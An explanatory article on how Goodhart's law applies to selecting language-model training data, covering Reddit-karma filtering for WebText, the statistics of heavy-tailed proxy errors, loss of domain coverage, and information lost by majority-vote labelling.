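# Goodhart's law in data curation: when filtering for approval removes useful training data

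## What is Goodhart's law, and why does choosing training data fall under it?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less reliable guide once people use it as a target. Economists first applied it to the money supply, and others have since found it in exam results, hospital statistics and scientific citation counts. It also applies to choosing training data for language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers cannot read all of that text, so they choose it using a score that stands in for what they actually want.

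GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a simple case. Its developers wanted web pages, as many and as varied as possible. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported serious quality problems in the obvious source, a public archive of the web called Common Crawl, and sorting the archive by hand would have been far too expensive. The developers instead relied on the votes of users of Reddit, a discussion site where people post links and vote on them. They collected only the pages behind links with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), which gave 45 million links. After removing duplicates, doing some further cleaning and leaving out links from after 2017, they had slightly over 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text, which they named WebText.

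In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that its threshold of three karma on Reddit was a "heuristic indicator" that other users had found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny", and not a measure of how much a language model would learn from the page. EleutherAI, a research group that later built a larger open version of the dataset, describes the minimum score in *OpenWebText2* as "a proxy for quality". A proxy is a measurable score used in place of the true objective, which for training data is how good the model turns out to be. Developers need proxies because nobody can tell that from a single page in advance.

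### From a pool of pages to a trained model

Most data curation follows the same steps. A developer gathers a pool, the full collection of data before any selection, and scores every item in it. The developer then discards items that score below a chosen threshold, trains a model on the rest, and evaluates the model on tests kept separate from the training data. If the results are good, the developer has a reason to use the same score again, perhaps with a higher threshold.

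The share of the pool that survives is the fraction kept, and the smaller it is, the stronger the selection. The open version of the Reddit dataset gives an idea of the scale. OpenWebText2 offers a raw collection of 69.5 million documents and a cleaned one of 17.1 million, so about a quarter of the documents survived. (That figure combines the minimum score of 3 with the removal of near-duplicates, and the effect of the votes alone would be somewhat milder.)

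Votes are only one source of scores. *Data, Data, and Data*, Held's university lecture on how developers assemble training text, describes filters that apply hand-written rules and filters that drop any page to which a small language model trained on clean text assigns too low a probability. A third kind uses a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how much they resemble a chosen reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains the procedure. The classifier learns to tell a small collection of supposedly good documents from a large collection of ordinary ones. It then scores every ordinary document, and the developer keeps the top fraction. These scores can indirectly reflect approval. For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI used a classifier trained to recognise text resembling WebText, so a page could be included because it looked like something Reddit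 users had upvoted.

All of this happens before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. After pretraining, developers use approval more directly. They train the model to answer questions and follow instructions, relying on raters, who are people (or models standing in for people) that judge items of data or the model's answers. Raters may show approval by giving a high rating, upvoting or preferring one answer over another. Records of such preferences make up preference data. A reward model learns from this data to predict approval, so it can score answers no rater has seen. A developer can then generate, say, 16 answers to a question and keep the one the reward model scores highest. This is called best-of-n selection, and it has the same structure as the Reddit filter.

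### Goodhart's remark

The British economist Charles Goodhart was talking about central banks, many of which began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s because it had moved together with nominal incomes and hence with inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure whose relationship with incomes had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a later first-person account, which a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart wrote that some deterioration was to be expected after the oil shock, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in exactly the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

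That observation led him to state his law at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The sentence is easiest to find today in the reprint of his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He had meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

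The best-known version came later, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell made the related point, now called Campbell's law, that the more a social statistic counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the activity it describes.

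Strathern's wording is easier to remember, but Goodhart's fits data selection better. Karma counts votes accurately before and after filtering, but the relationship between votes and usefulness may break down among the pages that pass the filter.

It is fair to object that Goodhart's law does not apply to filtering existing data. In Goodhart's account, relationships break down largely because people change their behaviour once they face a target, but a web page from 2014 does not change when somebody filters it in 2019. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, which criticises the broad modern use of the term, raises a similar doubt about whether the original law was about the purely statistical form of the effect. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, the standard reference for the broad use, concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart first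 discussed.

Goodhart's own example already involved selection, since each central bank had picked the steadiest of several relationships. The steadiest record in a group is usually steady partly by luck, which does not carry over into later years, so the chosen relationships could be expected to become somewhat less steady even if no bank or borrower changed its behaviour. A filter is exposed to the same effect, whether or not we call it Goodhart's law.

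### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Their formal model closely resembles data filtering. Each possible state has a true value *G*, which nobody can act on directly, and a measured value *M*. The decision-maker picks a threshold *c* and permits only the states where *M* ≥ *c*. In the Reddit filter, the states are documents, *M* is karma and *c* = 3.

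They distinguish four variants. The examples from data selection below are illustrations, apart from the one about answer length.

In **regressional** Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will not be the best players. Similarly, two equally useful pages may get different numbers of votes on Reddit because one was posted at a busy hour and got five, while the other was posted at four in the morning and got one. The pages above the threshold are therefore both better and luckier than average. Selection still helps in this simple case, but less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest of the four types to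 handle, since a statistician can discount every score for its expected noise. This corrects the estimate of each page's usefulness, but if the noise is alike for all pages, it doesn't change their ranking, so the filter keeps the same pages.

In the **extremal** form, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range may fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. Suppose that between 0 and 10 karma, links with more votes tend to lead to better pages. A link with 50,000 karma may still lead to a page no better than one with 50, because people may have upvoted it for a good joke or because a celebrity died. If a developer checks the proxy on typical pages and then keeps only the highest-scoring ones, the check doesn't cover the pages they keep.

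**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the decision-maker intervenes on the thing being measured and breaks the link between proxy and goal. Careful writers often cite their sources, so a quality classifier may come to score pages with references highly. A curator who has a program add references to every page will raise the scores without making the content any more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a related case in which a reward model may learn to favour length because informative answers tend to be long, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant define the causal variant more narrowly, as requiring somebody to change the text. Under their definitions, a curator who only selects long answers has a regressional or extremal problem.

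In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, other people respond to the proxy to serve their own aims. If a marketer learns that the next big training set will include any page with 3 karma, they can easily arrange three votes. GPT-2 was largely safe from this because WebText stops at December 2017, more than a year before OpenAI described the filter, and the voters didn't know they were choosing training data. People did manipulate Reddit votes in those years, but for other reasons. A developer who reuses a well-known filter on new pages doesn't have this protection.

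Regressional and extremal effects require only a score and a threshold, so they can arise even in a fixed archive that nobody has tampered with. They are therefore the natural starting point for studying data filters.

### A filter optimises by discarding

A filter raises a dataset's average score only by removing low-scoring pages. The pages it keeps are unchanged, whereas optimisation usually suggests improving something, as when an engineer adjusts a wing to reduce drag. The filtered dataset may also differ from the original pool in ways that nobody intended.

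Documents in the raw version of OpenWebText2 average about 2.8 kilobytes of text, compared with about 3.9 in the cleaned version, even though the filter has no rule favouring long pages. The removal of near-duplicates may account for part of the gap. Held points out that sampling evenly from upvoted pages gives extra weight to genres that are popular on Reddit, such as news.

How much a document adds to a dataset depends on which others are already there, so choosing the pages with the highest scores doesn't always produce the best dataset. Suppose a pool has six pages. Four are reports on the same football game, with scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8. The other two are a Basque grammar with a score of 4 and a guide to mending a tap with a score of 3. Keeping the top four raises the average score from 6.8 to 8.5, but it removes everything except four accounts of one game.

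Filtering has reduced the dataset's coverage, the range of subjects, styles and groups of people it represents, from three subjects to one. It has also reduced the dataset's informativeness, which is how much an ideal learner could find out from it about whatever the learner is trying to learn. The second match report adds little informativeness however well written it is, whereas the Basque grammar scored low but is the only page in the pool from which anyone could learn Basque. Curators already recognise part of this problem when they delete duplicates, since two identical pages have the same score and a threshold applied to each page separately can't detect that one is redundant.

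WebText was useful in a way that the votes did not measure. Its cleaning removed non-English pages, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, but Radford and colleagues found bits of French in the English pages, often with a translation alongside. In one, a man says he is not the cleverest in the world and then adds in French that he is no fool. GPT-2 began to learn translation from such passages, without any dataset made for the purpose. Presumably nobody upvoted a page because it could help a model learn translation. A stricter filter could have removed these pages while raising the dataset's average karma.

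Radford and colleagues had wanted this kind of accident. An earlier team had obtained its best results by keeping only the Common Crawl documents most similar to its target test. Radford's team did not copy this method because they did not want to assume in advance which tasks their model would perform. Reddit votes suited them because many people with different interests had cast them. A beekeeper who votes for a page about mites uses knowledge that no rule about punctuation can supply.

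But a karma filter draws on that knowledge only while the threshold is low. A page about mites can reach 3 karma with votes from a few beekeepers, but to reach 3,000 it needs votes from the general public, which is more interested in other things. The claim to be tested is therefore that *selection for approval can remove the content that made approval worth consulting*. This claim has a weak and a strong form, in terms taken from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). Under a weak Goodhart's law, pushing the proxy too far is useless for the true goal, and under a strong one it does harm.

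GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them, so a mild approval filter is at least compatible with a very good model for its time. But the paper doesn't report a matching model trained on unfiltered pages, or one trained with a threshold of 30 or 3,000 karma, so we can't tell how much the votes contributed or how far a developer could have raised the threshold before the model got worse.

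## How hard can one select on an imperfect score before selection stops helping?

A developer can work out part of the answer on paper before training anything. Suppose that every page in the pool has a true quality, which nobody can see, and that its score is

score = quality + error.

Quality here means how much the page would help the model by itself. The error is everything else that affects the score, such as the hour of posting. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, and we want to know how their average quality changes as the fraction kept gets smaller. For now, we ignore how many pages are left and how much they repeat one another.

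### Normal errors give diminishing returns

In the simplest version, quality and error are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. We measure quality in standard deviations from the pool's average, so an average page has quality 0 and about one page in six has quality above 1. We assume a correlation of 0.6 between score and quality. The errors then have a standard deviation of 1.33, so they contribute more to the differences in score than quality does.

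The average quality of the kept pages is the correlation multiplied by their average score, with the score measured in its own standard deviations. The top 10% of a normal distribution lies on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping 10% of the pages gives a mean quality of 0.6 × 1.75, or about 1.05. Keeping 1% gives about 1.60, and keeping 0.1% gives about 2.02. Successive tenfold cuts therefore raise mean quality by 1.05, 0.55 and 0.42. The gains shrink, but stricter selection never lowers mean quality. Whatever fraction is kept, the proxy achieves 60% of the gain from a perfect score.

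The correlation between score and quality, however, drops from 0.6 to just under 0.30 within the top 10% and to about 0.23 within the top 1%. The kept pages all have similar scores, so the remaining differences in score are weak predictors of quality. A developer who examined only the top 1% might decide that the score was nearly worthless, although selecting on it had raised average quality by 1.60 standard deviations.

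In Strathern's terms, the measure is no longer a good measure, yet selecting on it still helps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the case of normal distributions as only a very weak Goodhart's law because the correlation fades slowly as selection tightens. In this example, the correlation would still be about 0.14 among the top one in a million.

The steady improvement doesn't depend on the exact shape of the bell curve. A general result that the statistician Bradley Efron proved in 1965 implies that expected quality never falls as the score rises, provided quality and error are independent and both have "log-concave" distributions, meaning that the logarithm of each density never curves upwards. The normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify. Under these conditions, a higher threshold can't lower the average quality of the kept pages. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures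 on ℝ²* (Saumard and Wellner, 2017) gives a new proof of Efron's result and extends it to some cases where quality and error are not independent.

A weaker guarantee requires only that errors be independent of quality. The pages that pass a score threshold are then, on average, at least as good as a random sample. The essay *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023) contains a short proof. Among pages whose scores are all 2 points too high, a threshold of 5 keeps those with a quality of at least 3, and their average quality can't be below that of the whole group. The same holds for every other size of error, and because errors are independent of quality, each group has the same average quality as the full set of pages. The kept pages may still be worse than those a milder filter would have kept.

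### Why the rare, large errors matter most

Whether a stricter threshold helps depends on how much more likely a good page is to pass it than a bad one. With the normal errors above, a page of quality 1 is about 3.4 times as likely as a page of quality 0 to reach a score of 2, and about 15 times as likely to reach a score of 5. The advantage keeps growing because very large normal errors are so rare that a page needing a slightly smaller one is much more likely to pass.

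With exponential errors, the advantage of good pages over bad ones stops growing once the threshold is high enough. If we know that an exponential error is at least 3, the amount by which it exceeds 3 has the same distribution as the original error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combine such errors with a quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the average error is 0.25, a page of quality 1 is about 55 times as likely as a page of quality 0 to pass a threshold of 1, and the ratio is the same for a threshold of 2 or 10. Raising the threshold above 1 therefore doesn't change the mix of good and bad pages. Average quality stays level, and the correlation between score and quality within the kept set is exactly zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak Goodhart's law, under which further selection neither improves nor reduces quality.

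Power-law errors produce the strong law. Under a power law, the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks like *x* raised to a fixed negative power. If the power is −2.5, a page of quality 1 is 5.7 times as likely as a page of quality 0 to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10, and 1.03 times as likely to pass a threshold of 100. To pass a threshold of 100, the better page needs an error above 99 and the other needs an error above 100, and these are almost equally likely.

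The table covers both set-ups, with exponential errors that average 0.25 and power-law errors that start at 0.2. Over the whole pool, the correlation between score and quality is 0.76 in the exponential case and 0.70 in the power-law case.

| Fraction kept | Mean quality with exponential errors | Mean quality with power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
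| 1% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.56 |

With power-law errors, average quality peaks at about 0.83, when the developer keeps roughly 18% of the pages, and then falls back towards the pool's average of 0.50 as they keep fewer. A developer who tried keeping half the pages and then a tenth would see quality improve both times, and could not tell from those two trials that keeping only 1% would lower it.

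El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the correlation within the kept set can turn negative. With this power law, an error that exceeds a large value averages two thirds more than that value. To pass a threshold of 10, a page of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9, so its error averages 15 and its score 16. A page of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, so its score averages 16.7. Among the pages that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher.

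Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions of these results for errors that are independent of quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than those of any exponential distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, the average quality of the selected items eventually returns to the pool's average as the threshold rises. If the errors have tails sufficiently lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected items grows without limit.

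*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) explains this difference by comparing the most likely ways to reach a high score. When quality and error are normally distributed, a high score is more likely to combine moderately high quality with a moderately large error than to come from an extreme value of either. With heavy tails, a single extreme value is more likely, so nearly all of a very high score comes from whichever part has the heavier tail.

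Statisticians have long known a version of this. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace it to work from the 1970s on what to believe when an observation conflicts with prior expectations. A statistician should largely disregard either the observation or the expectation, depending on their distributions. If a bathroom scale that occasionally gives wild readings shows 900 kilograms, we learn very little about the person's weight.

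A filter can therefore keep working under strict selection if quality has a heavy tail, as it would if a few pages were worth thousands of ordinary ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if extreme quality is more common than extreme error, the score becomes an excellent guide at the top. Even when the errors have the heavier tail, harm may begin only when selection is very strict. In one of their examples, where quality and error both follow power laws and the errors are small overall, the harmful effect appears only when the developer keeps about one item in four million.

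### A cautious rule of thumb

From the power-law case El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selection. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share of the pool the developer can safely keep is about 48% (the paper prints 49%), so even with a very good proxy the developer should discard only about half. With a correlation of 0.99, that share falls to 14%. To keep 1% safely, the developer would need a correlation of 0.99995. This is a concern for anyone who filters web text, since no score that takes little compute is likely to be that accurate.

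However, the rule assumes that the goal has an upper limit and that errors are independent, follow a power law, and are small compared with the differences in quality. It also concerns the point at which the score may become misleading among the kept items, when their average quality can still be well above the pool's. At a correlation of 0.6 the formula gives 133%, which would rule out any filtering, yet with normal errors at that correlation the developer could keep 1% and gain 1.60 standard deviations. The formula would also rule out filtering in the table's power-law example, where keeping 18% was best and keeping 0.1% still beat the pool's average.

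The rule is better read as a warning that two proxies can have the same correlation with quality over the whole pool and still behave quite differently among the highest-scoring examples.

Kwa and colleagues note that compressing a heavy-tailed score can help when a developer trains a model to maximise a reward. But taking the logarithm of a page's votes does nothing for a filter that keeps a fixed fraction of pages, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Capping the score does make a difference. If every page with more than 50 votes counts as having 50, the developer can no longer select among those pages by votes, so the cap limits how strong the selection can be.

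### When errors depend on quality

The discussion of exponential and power-law errors has so far assumed that a page's error is independent of its quality. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found this implausible because the usual worry is extremal Goodhart, where a proxy fails in unusual cases. The essay acknowledges that independence fails in practice, partly because complicated plans can be both more consequential and harder to judge.

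Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that quality and error are independent. They first let the two be jointly normal with any degree of dependence. As long as quality varies more than error does, average quality keeps rising with the threshold, although the correlation between score and quality within the kept set goes to zero. They call this a benign Goodhart's law.

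Their condition is stricter than necessary. In the normal case, expected quality changes by a constant amount for each extra point of score, namely

(variance of quality + covariance) / variance of score,

where the covariance measures how quality and error vary together. This is negative only if good pages receive such bad errors that the score and quality are negatively correlated across the entire pool. A developer could discover that by having experts judge a random sample of pages, without ever trying a strict threshold.

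Outside the normal case, dependence can do much more harm and be much harder to notice. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, large errors happen mainly to pages of low quality. Average quality then falls towards its lowest possible value as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, average quality is about a hundredth of a point in one version and about a ten-thousandth in another whose errors have a much lighter tail. A lighter tail helps the developer when errors are independent, but here it ties large errors more closely to very low quality.

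Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also define a "strong" law more narrowly than El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) did, requiring the goal to fall to its minimum. Under the 2025 definition, the power-law errors in the table would count as weak because they only bring quality back to the pool's average.

The errors don't even need heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote in which quality is normal and the score is exactly right for every page more than one standard deviation from the average. Pages in the middle have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are unbiased, since they average zero at every level of quality. Keeping the top 37% gives a mean quality of about 0.74, but keeping the top 5% gives only about 0.34, because the highest scores go mostly to mediocre pages with large errors. (The footnote gives the eventual limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1,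 so quality slowly recovers after the fall, but it never rises without limit as it would with independent normal errors.)

Similarly, a web page classifier may score textbooks and spam accurately but score pages full of tables erratically, because it has seen few of them. If those pages are moderately useful, a strict threshold would favour the ones the classifier happened to overrate.

If the errors depend on quality, selection can also make the kept pages worse than a random sample, which can't happen with independent errors. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case in which the worst items have the most extreme errors, equally likely to be positive or negative. The error is unbiased at every level of quality, so a check for bias would not detect the problem. But only the worst items ever receive enormous positive errors, so they dominate the kept set when the threshold is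 high enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can happen even if the variance of the errors is the same at every level of quality, and in their construction the average quality of the kept set falls without limit as the threshold rises.

Such constructions show that this behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs with real scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. When one of them scored 16,000 short texts generated by a chat model, the scores were close to normally distributed. Scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret, but overall the evidence suggested that the scores had light tails, and so the errors probably did too.

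*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that optimizing too hard for a reward model's score made answers worse. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause such a decline, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depended on quality. They also say the reward models in that study may have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones Kwa and colleagues tested.

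### Losing a domain while average quality rises

A filter can also do harm when the pages it picks are good. Suppose the pool is half encyclopedia articles and half answers from internet forums, and the two halves are equally useful. The developer scores pages with a quality classifier whose reference set is mostly encyclopedic. Scores in each half are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but articles average 0 and forum answers average −1.

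With a threshold of 0, half the articles pass but only 16% of the forum answers do, so forum answers make up about 24% of the kept data. Their share falls to about 12.5% at a threshold of 1 and about 5.6% at a threshold of 2. From a pool of a million pages, a threshold of 2 keeps about 11,400 articles and 675 forum answers.

The score may be a good guide to quality within each domain, so the average quality of the kept pages can keep rising as selection gets stricter. But if developers test the model equally on both domains, half of its result depends on a domain from which it has seen 675 pages. A random sample of the same total size would have contained about 6,000 pages from that domain. Whether the filtered data produces a worse model depends on how much better the kept pages are and how much the model can learn about one domain from the other.

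The light tails that made normal errors safe for average quality also make this loss of coverage more severe. When tails are light, raising the threshold magnifies the effect of any consistent difference in score, whether it comes from quality or from a classifier's preference for encyclopedic prose. If the scores had power-law tails, the one-point handicap would matter less and less as the threshold rose, and the two domains would move back towards equal shares.

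A domain can also almost disappear without having a lower average score. Suppose both domains average 0, but forum answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 because the classifier detects fewer differences among them. At a threshold of 0, they make up half of the kept data. At a threshold of 1, their share is again about 12.5%, and at a threshold of 2, it is about 0.14%. A developer who compared only the domains' average scores would have no reason to expect this.

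So ordinary noise alone can't explain why a stricter filter produces a worse model. If plenty of pages remain, the decline requires heavy-tailed errors, errors that depend on quality, or a loss of coverage. Comparing the filtered pages with a random sample of the same size can help narrow down the cause. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can cancel the benefit of filtering, but they can't make the kept pages worse on average than random ones. If the random sample trains a better model by more than chance would explain, the developer should look for errors that depend on quality or kinds of text the filter removed.

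## When does discarding data or disagreement destroy information?

So far we have given each page its own quality and ignored how much the pages repeat one another. But a model learns from the whole dataset, so we also need a way to compare datasets. The statistician David Blackwell provided one in a 1950 paper on comparing experiments.

### Blackwell's ordering

Suppose one weather station publishes temperatures to a tenth of a degree, and another publishes the same readings rounded to the nearest degree. Anyone with the precise readings can round them, but no one can recover the tenths from the rounded readings alone. In Blackwell's ordering, one source is at least as informative as another if someone with the first could produce the second from it, without knowing anything more about what the sources describe. The procedure may involve chance, such as adding random errors.

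According to Blackwell's theorem, a more informative source lets people do at least as well on average as a less informative one, whatever decision they face and however they weigh mistakes. They can always turn the more informative source into the less informative one and then decide as they would have with that one alone.

The ordering leaves many pairs unranked. For example, nobody can produce the Basque grammar mentioned earlier from the guide to mending a tap, or vice versa, so which is more useful depends on what the reader needs to do.

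*Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) applies the ordering to data curation. It treats a dataset as evidence about the unknown true model, meaning the parameter values that govern how the data arise. A curation method takes a dataset, perhaps with some additional information, and returns a modified one. The paper calls the method "strategic" if anyone could have produced the modified dataset from the original alone, even when the curated data give a better test score.

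### Deletion with and without new judgements

Applying a rule that drops every page under 50 words requires only the pool. Anyone with the pool could do it, so the shorter dataset can't be more informative than the pool. The same argument applies to deleting duplicates, although exact copies usually add so little information that the loss is tiny. It also applies to adding text written by a model trained on the same pool.

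Discarding data can make a dataset more useful when new judgements guide what to remove. Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and 100 of the labels are wrong. An expert identifies the mislabelled photographs and the developer deletes them. The remaining 900 may well teach a model more than the original 1,000, because the expert supplied knowledge that the dataset lacked. Upvotes and ratings can add information in the same way, and so can a quality classifier if its reference set contains information that the data being filtered doesn't.

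The judgements also have to be relevant to what the model is supposed to learn. Chen and colleagues show that deleting examples according to a feature unrelated to the right answer can't add information. This would apply to sorting the photographs by background colour, and to filtering Reddit links by the hour they were posted if the hour is unrelated to what the pages contain.

Suppose the developer instead keeps all 1,000 photographs and records the expert's verdict beside each one. Anyone with this annotated set can produce the filtered set by deleting the 100 rejected photographs, so *the filtered set is never more informative than the full set with the verdicts attached*. In this example it is less informative. There are only two possible labels, so a photograph wrongly labelled "cat" must show a dog. The verdicts therefore allow the 100 wrong labels to be corrected, giving 1,000 correct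 labels, while the filtered set has only 900.

However, the theorem concerns an ideal learner, and a limited one may benefit from deletion. Suppose nine thermometers in a room read 20 degrees and a tenth, which is broken, reads 90. A learner that averages the readings gets 27. Deleting the odd reading brings the average to 20, even though the deletion used no information beyond the readings. An ideal learner that knew how often thermometers break would have largely ignored the 90 without deleting it.

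Ordinary language-model training is closer to averaging, in that a page of spam counts as much as a page of a textbook unless the developer arranges otherwise. With a fixed training budget, each page of spam also takes the place of something better. Filters can therefore work very well without contradicting Blackwell's theorem. The theorem does imply that if a filter adds no new judgements, any benefit comes from the learner's limitations, and a better learner might not need the filter.

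### Test scores can rise while information falls

Chen and colleagues worry that judging a curation method by test scores rewards making the training data resemble the test. They propose a different measure, the mutual information between the curated data and the test data. It is the average, over many pairs of datasets, of the logarithm of

probability of the test data given the training data / probability of the test data beforehand.

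Curation that can only lose information can't raise this average.

Computing these probabilities directly is impractical for a whole dataset. Chen and colleagues instead train Bayesian models, which assign a probability to every possible setting of their parameters. They train one on the curated data *D*, one on the test data *T* and one on both together. For any setting η, the ratio above equals

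[p(η | *D*) × p(η | *T*)] / [p(η) × p(η | *D*, *T*)].

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the two are equally likely. The training data are one flip and the test data are another, and both land heads. If η is the 80% setting, its probability is 0.5 before any flips, 0.8 after seeing one head and 0.94 after seeing both. The formula gives (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.94), or about 1.36, so seeing the training flip makes the test flip 1.36 times as likely. Using the 20% setting for η gives the same answer.

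Chen and colleagues then compared deleting images they had deliberately mislabelled with deleting images until some irrelevant feature was as common in each class as in the test set. The tasks were to distinguish the digit 0 from the digit 1 on coloured backgrounds, airplanes from cars under altered brightness or contrast, and cats from dogs in different artistic styles. Each dataset had between 80 and 480 images, and both methods deleted the same number.

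| Task | Wrong labels removed: change in information | Wrong labels removed: change in accuracy (points) | Matched to the test set: change in information | Matched to the test set: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | +13.59 | +0.31 | −13.96 | +0.54 |
| Airplanes and cars | +1.53 | +7.29 | −4.68 | +0.82 |
| Cats and dogs | +20.95 | +2.74 | −2.75 | +1.00 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases, while the information measure fell whenever the researchers had matched the data to the test set. On the digits, matching even raised accuracy more than removing wrong labels did. (The signs are more reliable than the sizes, since Chen and colleagues found that the measure's absolute accuracy depends heavily on the assumptions given to the Bayesian model.)

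The higher test scores were still real. The researchers used logistic regression, a simple method that can mistake a background colour for a clue about the digit, and deleting images to change the mix of colours probably reduced the harm this did to test accuracy. If the model will only be used on data like the test set, the developer may be happy to lose some information in exchange for higher scores. That information would matter to a better learner, or on data with a different mix of colours.

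In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues drew three sets of 5,000 from about 50,000 preference comparisons between answers. One set was chosen at random, one was spread evenly over different kinds of example, and one contained examples that closely resembled one another. They trained a small language model as a reward model on each set. The set of similar examples did best on a test drawn from the same source, with 92.61% accuracy against 92.24% for the random set and 92.16% for the evenly spread set. The order reversed on preferences from Reddit communities, where the similar set scored 57.12%, the random set 57.48% and the evenly spread set 57.60%. The information measure ranked the three sets in the same order as the Reddit test.

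On the Reddit test, the best and worst selections differ in accuracy by about half a percentage point, and Chen and colleagues report no margin of error, though they call the repetitive data's result a "performance collapse". Three selections can be ranked in only six ways, so the measure had a one-in-six chance of matching the Reddit ranking by luck. The controlled image experiments are much stronger evidence that test scores can rise when information is lost.

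### What a vote throws away

Raters supply new judgements that can make a dataset more informative. Developers often ask several raters about each item and then reduce their answers to one label. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes how projects usually do this. They choose the most common label, and if no label has a majority, they discard the item or ask another rater. Some stricter projects allow at most one dissenting rater, or none. All these rules use only the votes, so the result can't be more informative than the votes.

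Suppose five raters judge two items independently. Each rater approves item A with probability 0.6 and item B with probability 0.9. If the developer keeps only items on which all five agree, whether for or against, A survives about 9% of the time and B about 59%. If half the pool were items like A and half were items like B, this filter would reduce the share of A-type items to about 13%. The A-type items that remained would also appear undisputed.

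A majority vote keeps both items but usually hides the difference between them. A wins approval 68% of the time and B 99% of the time, so both are labelled "approved" about two times in three. Someone who sees all five votes and uses the best strategy can guess whether an unnamed item is A or B correctly 79% of the time. That falls to 65% with only the majority label and 50% with no votes.

With more raters, the full set of votes gives a better estimate of how divided raters are, but the majority label reflects less of that division. Two in five raters reject A, yet a majority of 101 raters would approve it about 98% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels would learn to be almost certain that A is approved.

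### When a majority vote is the safer choice

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies how discarding disagreement affects a model trained on the labels, using a simplified case in which *m* raters each give every item a yes-or-no label. All the raters share one underlying rule, a weighted sum of the item's features. The further an item lies from the boundary between yes and no, the more likely each rater is to choose the correct side. A learner must recover the rule from either all the raw labels or one majority label per item.

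Raw labels are better than majority labels if the learner's assumptions about the raters are right. As the number of raters, *m*, grows, the squared error in locating the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* with raw labels and, in the standard case, to 1/√*m* with majority labels. Going from 25 raters to 100 therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter with raw labels but only to half with majority labels. With many raters, the majority is nearly certain to be right except on items that split the raters almost evenly. Only those items, roughly a fraction 1/√*m* of the data, still help locate the boundary.

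Majority labels also make the model overconfident, and this gets worse as *m*, the number of labelers per item, grows. Cheng and colleagues prove that no number of majority labels is enough to recover the correct level of confidence without knowing how many people voted on each item or how their reliability varies with its difficulty.

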